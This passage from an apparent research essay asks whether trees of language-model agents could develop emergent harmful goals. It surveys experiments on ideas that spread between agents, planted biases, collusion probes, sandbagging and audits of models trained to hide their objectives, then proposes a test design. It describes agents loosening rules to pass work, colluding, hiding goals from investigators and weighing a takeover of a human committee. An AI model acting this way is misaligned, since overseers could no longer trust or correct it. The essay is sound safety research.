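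A warning would probably help less against the method that Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied in *Thought Virus*. They found three-digit numbers that a model associates with unrelated things. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a fondness for 613 makes the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They told the first of six agents to love such a number and spread that love, and each agent then wrote to the next. They discarded the few conversations in which an agent mentioned the animal.

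On average, discussing the chosen numbers instead of random ones made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name the lion and the last agent about twice as likely. The effect clearly reached the last agent for only three of the ten animals tested. A similar test with three agents measured truthfulness. Numbers chosen to make the model less truthful lowered quiz accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 points in the third, compared with numbers chosen for the opposite effect. Only the first agent had special instructions, so the bias in later agents had to come from the conversation, but its effect on truthfulness was tiny.

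These numbers could be a problem for Christiano's defence, which assumes that anything able to corrupt a participant must be fairly complicated. A three-digit number is short enough to pass almost any limit. In the experiment, though, the number came inside an ordinary conversation about it, and the resulting bias was slight, which is much less serious than sabotage. The associations differ from model to model, so such a bias spreads most easily through a group of identical agents. HCH is such a group, but nobody knows whether people have hidden associations that would spread in this way.

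The effect of a bias also depends on where it enters. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) planted explicit biases in networks of agents. In a network built around one central agent, a bias in that agent altered about 27% of the other agents' decisions by the study's measure. Planting the bias in up to three of the four outer agents hardly affected the central agent's final decision. If call trees work similarly, a biased root is much more dangerous than a biased call at the bottom. This agrees with the earlier observation that an idea can't multiply on its way up a tree.

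### Which parts of the worry the experiments test

| Experiment | Nearest route in the worry about HCH | Where the goal came from |
|---|---|---|
| Business teams (Shen and colleagues) | Harmless questions add up | The user assigned it; the team dropped the limits on it |
| Two advertising agents (Agrawal and colleagues) | None, though the group loses a good property that its members have | Both agents had the firm's goal from the start; acting without approval was new |
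| Price setting (Anthropic) | None, since the sellers compete | Profit was assigned; collusion was a new means |
| Incompatible rewrites (Anthropic) | None, since the jobs conflict | Assigned; the contests were a new way to settle the conflict |
| Self-spreading ideas (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | A message turns a participant; partly, an idea evolves | Researchers planted it |
| Hidden associations (Weckbecker and colleagues) | A message turns a participant, though only slightly | Researchers planted a preference, which is weaker than a goal |

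None of these experiments tests whether an idea that arises unaided can evolve into a goal. Such an experiment would start with well-meaning agents and no planted idea, give them time to copy and alter one another's messages, and check whether anything they passed on began to steer them. Papadopoulos and colleagues come closest. They found some evidence that the ideas in their experiment adapted during longer runs, but those ideas already contained instructions to spread.

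Anderson expects this kind of evolution to favour ambitious goals. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others, which may spread its goal further. Anderson calls this argument speculative and notes that the July swarm pursued only the modest goal of passing its test. An ambitious goal might also alarm more of the agents that hear about it, as the harmful ideas in *Mind Viruses* apparently did.

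Experiments have also only partly tested whether groups search for a harmful plan. The business-team experiments show that dividing up work can remove an ethical limit, but the tasks already rewarded bad conduct. Nobody blocked a team's plan to see whether the team would find another way to cause the same harm.

### Planted ideas and small groups

Planted ideas may make the danger look greater than it is. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite their ideas repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best, so these ideas are probably catchier than most that an agent would come up with during ordinary work. They also looked for such ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts, none very successful. On this view, it is reassuring that a short warning stopped even ideas designed to spread.

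But an idea that arises during work may spread for a different reason than a planted one, and Anderson suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. Agents in the July swarm passed on the false belief about the grader because it seemed to matter for their tasks. It contained no request to copy it, so a warning about ideas that promote their own spread would probably not have stopped it. Experiments with planted ideas can show that a channel carries messages between agents, but not which messages agents would come up with or whether a defence against one type would stop the rest.

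The habits of the model that wrote the ideas can also look like effects of selection. The most successful ideas in *Mind Viruses* often used strange language about consciousness, resonance and networks of "nodes". Most of this language was about as common when Papadopoulos and colleagues asked the same model for fresh ideas, with no selection. Talk of resonance, for example, appeared in 29% of the fresh ideas and 22% of the evolved ones. The language was therefore mostly a habit of the model, although removing it did make the ideas spread less well on average.

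One objection to controlled experiments is that their groups are too small and run too briefly. The software teams in *Mind Viruses* had six members and ran for 30 turns, and Anthropic's rival programmers had four hours. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used networks of 18 to 42 agents, which it describes as typical of current systems, but repeated its tests with only two random seeds. Many of the belief changes it measured did not show in what the agents wrote, so even a careful reader of their messages could have missed them.

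Small experiments can still measure some things well. The chain of meetings gives an estimate of how likely an idea is to pass from one agent to the next, which can be multiplied by any number of contacts. Some of the artificial conditions may also exaggerate the danger. The agents in the chain mostly had nothing else to do, and could edit their own standing instructions. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave them tasks, infected agents often became distracted and forgot to pass the idea on. When ideas had to spread through posts on an imitation of Moltbook, the researchers' usual method failed to produce one that did.

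Experiments with small groups are much more likely to miss ideas that agents rarely start on their own. If one agent in a thousand would start a dangerous idea without prompting, a team of six would contain such an agent in only about one run in 167, while a swarm of 1,200 would contain at least one about 70% of the time. Agents might then need to copy the idea for days before it changed into something that looked like a goal, and none of these experiments ran that long.

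## How much is the null result worth, and what test would be worth more?

Researchers have read thousands of records and run many experiments without finding a harmful goal that arose among components with no leaning towards it. How far this should reassure anyone depends on how likely they were to find one if such goals do arise. Bayes' rule, the formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact relationship. Let $p$ be the probability that someone gives beforehand to the claim that large trees of well-meaning reasoners develop harmful goals. Let $s$ be the sensitivity of a test, meaning the probability of a positive result if the claim is true. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability after a null result is

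$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

Suppose someone starts with a 30% credence that goal pursuit can emerge in language-model call trees (the figure is only an illustration). A test on a two-level tree run by fixed code could easily miss a real effect, because ideas have almost no time to evolve. If the test would miss the effect 98% of the time, a null result lowers the 30% to 29.6%. If it would miss the effect only 20% of the time, a null result lowers the 30% to 7.9%.

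The weak test was still worth running, even though a null result should change one's mind very little, because a positive result would have been strong evidence. If the test gives a false positive only one time in a thousand, a positive result would have raised the same person's estimate from 30% to about 90%.

Repeating a weak test helps only if each repeat has an independent chance of finding the effect. If a hundred shallow tests each had an independent 2% chance, they would all miss a real effect about 13% of the time, and a null result from all of them would lower the probability that the effect exists from 30% to 5.4%. But shallow tests mostly miss it for the same reason. If there is only a 2% chance that two levels are enough for a goal to form at all, a hundred two-level tests can't lower that probability below 29.6%.

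*PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) shows that a short test can miss even a very common effect. In each of ten rounds, two agents each do a task and then judge the other's work. The rule is to accept work only after reading its complete log. The logs are too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time. But the feedback marks a rejection as wrong whenever the work was correct, which it was in 87% of cases. After a few rounds, agents write themselves notes that loosen the rule, and both start accepting work they haven't checked.

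An earlier study that Luo and colleagues cite found this in 93.6% of runs across ten models. It never happens in the first round, so a one-round test would have had a sensitivity of zero. (It isn't an emergent goal, since the feedback rewards each agent for breaking the rule. When Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary agent with one they had trained to resist, the ordinary agent behaved as before.)

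In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to judging absent evidence by probabilities alone. Scientists who study the distant past often argue from what they have not found, even though they seldom had much chance of finding it. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them further hypotheses to investigate. By that standard, the null result for call trees is useful because it raises the question of whether goal pursuit would emerge with more depth, more time, a common memory or training. This is a reason to run more experiments, but it adds no reason to think that HCH is safe.

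### How common could failures still be?

A null result also limits how often something happens. If each of $n$ independent runs has a probability $r$ of showing a hidden goal, the probability that none of them does is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives roughly

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, a clean record over $n$ trials would have been less than 5% likely. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit this "rule of three" to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), and call it very accurate for large $n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when a report lists no complications. An operation that has gone well for 60 patients could still go badly wrong for one in 20.

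If no hidden goals are found in 1,600 runs, about as many as Cemri and colleagues labelled, the 95% upper limit on how often they occur is 0.19%. That would be reassuring if the labellers had been certain to notice a hidden goal. If they would have noticed only one in five, the limit rises to 0.94%. Their detection rate may have been even lower, because their list of failures had no entry for hidden goals.

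The runs were not independent either. Cemri and colleagues used 17 combinations of system, task set and model, and three of the seven systems supplied more than four-fifths of the runs. If the chance of a hidden goal depends on the combination, we learn much less from a hundred runs of one combination than from a hundred runs of different ones. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same combination, the usual correction for clustered samples makes the collection equivalent to about 155 independent runs. The limit is then 1.9% for perfect readers and nearly 10% for readers who notice one case in five. In the worst case, where all runs of a combination behave alike, there are only 17 independent trials and the limit is about 16% even for perfect readers.

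Collections of incidents are even harder to turn into a rate, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. But an agent that did either would be less likely to appear on the list, so the method is biased toward this null result. METR acknowledges it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

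The same rule applies to Christiano's proposed search for messages that could corrupt a careful person. If people test $10^8$ random queries and find no attack, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in $10^8$. A tree that makes $10^{12}$ calls on similar queries could therefore still contain as many as 30,000 failures, though the actual number may be lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people use its results in further calculations.

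A much lower rate could still cause trouble. If one query in a billion were an attack, the search would find nothing 90% of the time, yet the tree would contain about 1,000 failures. Lowering the limit to three failures in the whole tree would take $10^{12}$ clean queries, or five million years for one person at the rate Christiano assumed, though deliberately looking for attacks would shorten this. The search also covers only messages that corrupt a single participant. It could find no attack in a tree where ideas evolve or where harmless questions add up to a harmful search.

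### Measuring what a search misses

The sensitivities so far have been guesses. Researchers can measure sensitivity with positive controls, cases where they have planted the thing that others must find. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this for single models in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit systematic errors in the automated system that scores a model's answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

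Three out of four teams suggests a sensitivity of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which planted models that deliberately underperform, had a similar problem: it used ten models but only one team of investigators, who couldn't repeat the game once they knew the answers. Some methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the investigators knew which models were underperforming, which made the task much easier.

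*AuditBench* addresses the shortage of human investigators by using an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3. They did this by training on either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in all. The investigator had ten guesses for each model and succeeded if any of them was right.

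The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Success also depended on how the model had acquired the behaviour, averaging 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. If these last two rates were the sensitivities of a test for emergent goals, a null result would lower a 30% probability that such goals are present to about 17% or 25%, respectively. The investigator also knew there was something to find, which people who read ordinary logs do not.

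Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and still guessed wrong. One model grew more cheerful as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries that described this directly, but mistook the cheerfulness for a tendency to please the user. People who read the logs of a call tree could misread a hidden goal in the same way.

A test also needs negative controls, with nothing planted, to show how often investigators raise a false alarm. In *AuditBench*, one tool that pushed models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have. In a blind audit in 2026, Anthropic mixed two harmless models with three saboteurs and asked a human auditor, helped by an AI, to pick out the saboteurs. The false-alarm rate matters most when a result is positive. Suppose a test catches 80% of real cases, and someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a case is real. A positive result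 should raise that to 87% if the test gives false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, but only to 63% if it gives them in 20%.

### Planted cases can mislead

A planted case is useful only if training actually produced the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If the other six had shown nothing, a perfect method would have found seven out of 13 and looked mediocre. Anthropic made a comparable check when it released an open copy of the model from the 2025 audit, confirming that the hidden objective affected the model's behaviour in situations unlike its training and that the model concealed the objective from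 automated questioning.

A planted goal can also be too easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical questions. An AI auditor was much more successful with models that openly used the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79 between open use and the auditor's success. Experimenters who plant only goals that the model mentions in its reasoning will therefore overestimate how well their method would find a goal that the model doesn't mention.

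Investigators who plant a goal to test their methods may also detect the planting instead of the goal. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity, on groups of three to eight agents voting between two options. Some agents had secret instructions to push the wrong option, and published probes had seemed almost perfect at spotting them. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one published probe scored 0.46 at telling the colluders from the refusers.

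Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its examples, and it scored 1.00. The score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from what the model read, because the probe had mostly been detecting text about collusion. When they instead trained the goal into the model and gave no instruction, their probes scored 0.995. This is more encouraging, although the probes may have detected some other trace of that training. A test for emergent goals should therefore plant goals in its controls in several ways and include harmless cases that contain the same suspicious text.

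### Building a better test

The new test needs a job that lasts long enough for ideas to evolve. Suppose a tree of agents chooses suppliers for a group of hospitals over 50 simulated weeks. Each week the agent at the top decides how to split up the work and which sub-agents to start, then reads their reports, which it can quote the following week. By the earlier count, this allows up to 100 generations of copying. The instructions mention price and quality but give no reason to favour any particular firm.

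**The channel.** In some runs, the agents also share a message board that keeps its contents from week to week. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has already tested the effect of a channel by comparing a cooperative group in which two agents had a secret channel with a group that had only a public one. With no prompt to collude, the pair's advantage over the other agents rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. That count alone is weak evidence, because if the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more rises would occur about a third of the time. When prompts told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, and 15 or more rises would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The prompted pairs serve as a positive control because they show that the measure responds to collusion.

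Nakamura and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate. The hospital test has a similar problem, because a message board also gives each agent more memory. A third group of runs would control for the extra memory by giving each agent a private notebook as large as its share of the board. If a tendency appears with the board but not with the notebooks, contact between agents is the likely cause.

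Two versions of the same model would train on the same tasks for the same time, one with its components trained separately and the other with the whole tree trained together. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) showed in *Avalon-M1* that whole-tree training is practical, even though it is hard to tell which agent helped. They trained a model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who share a message board and all receive the same reward.

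Zarov and colleagues also tested the trained groups for dangerous behaviour. In 300 runs with 2,400 agents, no agent took control away from a human committee, although most considered it. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such takeovers is 1% of runs. But the runs were divided equally among ten stages of training, so only 30 used the final model, and the limit for that model is about 10%.

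The runs did become less likely to report concerns during the training. At the first stage tested, every run reported at least one concern to an independent inspector. From the second stage on, at most 7% of runs either did so or petitioned the committee. Nobody can tell whether the shared reward caused this drop, because Zarov and colleagues could not afford a matching run that trained a single agent on the same tasks. The hospital test would need that comparison to separate the effects of group training from those of training in general.

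Nobody knows in advance what an emergent goal would be, so investigators could use half of the runs to list outcomes that the trees reach suspiciously often, then test that list on the other half. With 20 candidates and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Each test therefore needs a stricter threshold, about 0.25%, to keep the overall chance near 5%.

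A statistical method from *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) could help draw up the list. It measures how much better three agents together predict the group's result than the most informative pair among them does. A large difference suggests the group is doing something its members aren't doing separately. It doesn't show the group has a goal, because a well-run team would also score highly. The estimates also become unreliable when the data cover few time steps.

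Suppose the trees keep choosing one firm, and their reports cite its delivery record. The investigators save a run at that point and restart it many times. In half of the copies they delete the delivery record, and in the other half they delete an equally long passage that had no bearing on the choice. If the trees in the first half still come to prefer the firm, but for other reasons, the investigators delete the evidence for those reasons too. A tree with no goal might return to the same firm by chance 20% of the time after one deletion, but it would do so after each of three deletions less than 1% of the time.

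*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied a similar idea to one agent navigating a grid. The agent's performance was affected by the grid's difficulty but not by irrelevant changes, as one would expect of something pursuing a goal. But objects that merely looked like goals also influenced it. Investigators would have to check that the firm doesn't attract the tree for an equally shallow reason, such as its name resembling a word in the instructions.

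Investigators can test each component alone in two steps, because the messages it received inside the tree may contain ideas from other components. First, they give it the same job without those messages. They keep everything else the same, so that a goal that appears only in graded work can still appear. If the component still steers towards the firm, the goal is inherited. If it doesn't, they put the messages back. If it now steers, it picked up the goal from what it read, and they can trace the messages back to see whether any component started out with the goal. If no component steers in either step but the tree does, the goal must come from how the components are combined.

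### Planting a goal that no component has

The models with planted goals in the audits described above can't serve as controls for an emergent goal, because the tree gets its goal from a component that experimenters trained to have it. In a proper control, no individual component can have the goal.

One way is to split a strategy between two components, like the agent that stamps its figures "verified" and the agent that skips stamped figures. Experimenters could train several such pairs of habits, so that if someone bans stamps, another pair has the same effect. Neither component alone would steer towards false reports, but the tree would keep producing them. Another way is to have the top agent ask the two questions from the hospital example: what the director wants and which policy scores best. Ideas might also evolve, so a third set of controls could start with a mildly catchy message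 on the board. This set would be partly artificial because somebody has to write the message, but it would show whether investigators can follow an idea as it changes.

The rule of three, applied to missed cases, gives a rough idea of how many planted trees the test needs as controls. If investigators find the goal in all of 14 trees, we can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 20% of such cases. If they miss one, they need 22 trees in total for the same confidence. These numbers apply to each type of control separately, because investigators who are good at finding split strategies may be bad at following ideas.

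The test needs a larger number of unplanted trees. If an emergent goal arises in one tree in a hundred and investigators catch 80% of cases, they need about 375 trees for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Those trees should cover as many different models and tasks as possible. Otherwise the investigators would repeat the mistake of counting a hundred similar runs as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

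The possible explanations then predict different results:

| Check | No goal | Inherited goal | Emergent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | The outcome stops, apart from luck | It returns by another route | It returns by another route |
| Run each component alone, without messages from the others | None steers towards the outcome | At least one does | None does |
| Put the messages back | Still none | The same component does, perhaps more strongly | Some do if an idea evolved; none does if harmless questions added up |
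| Move components to a new tree | The outcome doesn't follow any of them | It follows the component that has the goal | It doesn't follow any of them unless they take the messages along |
| Replace the board with private notebooks | Little change | The goal remains, though the component may find less help | It disappears if it depended on an idea spreading across the board |
| Run for more weeks | No steady trend | Usually visible from the start | Appears late if an idea has to evolve; may appear at once if questions add up |
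| Compare the two kinds of training | Little difference | Depends on which training gave the component its goal | More common with whole-tree training if the reward built the strategy |

A constant preference that vanishes when someone blocks its route is only a bias, and belongs in the first column.

The last row matters most for HCH. If emergent goals appeared only after whole-tree training, the likely cause would be the reward, which HCH doesn't have. If they also appeared among separately trained components, but only when those components could use the message board, the result would be close to what Christiano and Wentworth describe.

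### Goals that the test could miss or misread

A concealed goal can look exactly like no goal. A tree that noticed the blocks might give up its preferred firm and wait until the investigators had gone. Reading the messages might not reveal the goal either. In 57% of the attempts at collusion that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. If a quarter of real goals were too well concealed for any check, and investigators caught 80% of the others, the sensitivity would be 60%. A null result would then lower someone's estimate of the probability that the tree has a goal from 30% to 15%.

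The controls probably make the test look more sensitive than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a narrow behaviour trained deliberately may leave clearer traces than one that emerges more gradually. A goal that had evolved over 100 generations might be spread across many messages and habits, so that no single component or sentence reveals it.

Positive results can be ambiguous too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that there is no easy way to remove ambiguity about what goal a system has. A tree that keeps returning to one supplier might be promoting that firm, avoiding blame for a risky change, or saving itself paperwork. Investigators could distinguish these explanations by offering a different firm that is equally safe and needs no forms. But other descriptions will always fit the same behaviour, so investigators should name the outcome and the blocks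 in advance and claim only that the tree steers towards that outcome.

Applying the result to people requires another assumption. Suppose the model trees have a 50% chance of developing harmful goals if HCH would, and a 10% chance if HCH would not, perhaps because of the models' training. If a test on the models has 80% sensitivity and no false alarms, a null result would lower a 30% probability that HCH would develop harmful goals to about 22%, and a positive result would raise it to about 68%. Even a very good test on models would therefore leave a lot of room for disagreement about HCH.

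Experiments with people could narrow the gap. Participants could answer short questions, read one another's answers and pass on what seemed important, under the same limits as the model trees. A hundred generations of 20 people would take 2,000 participants, each needed only once. Their ideas might die out sooner because the participants would not be copies of one person. But if the same kinds of message survived among people as among models, the 50% in the calculation should be higher.
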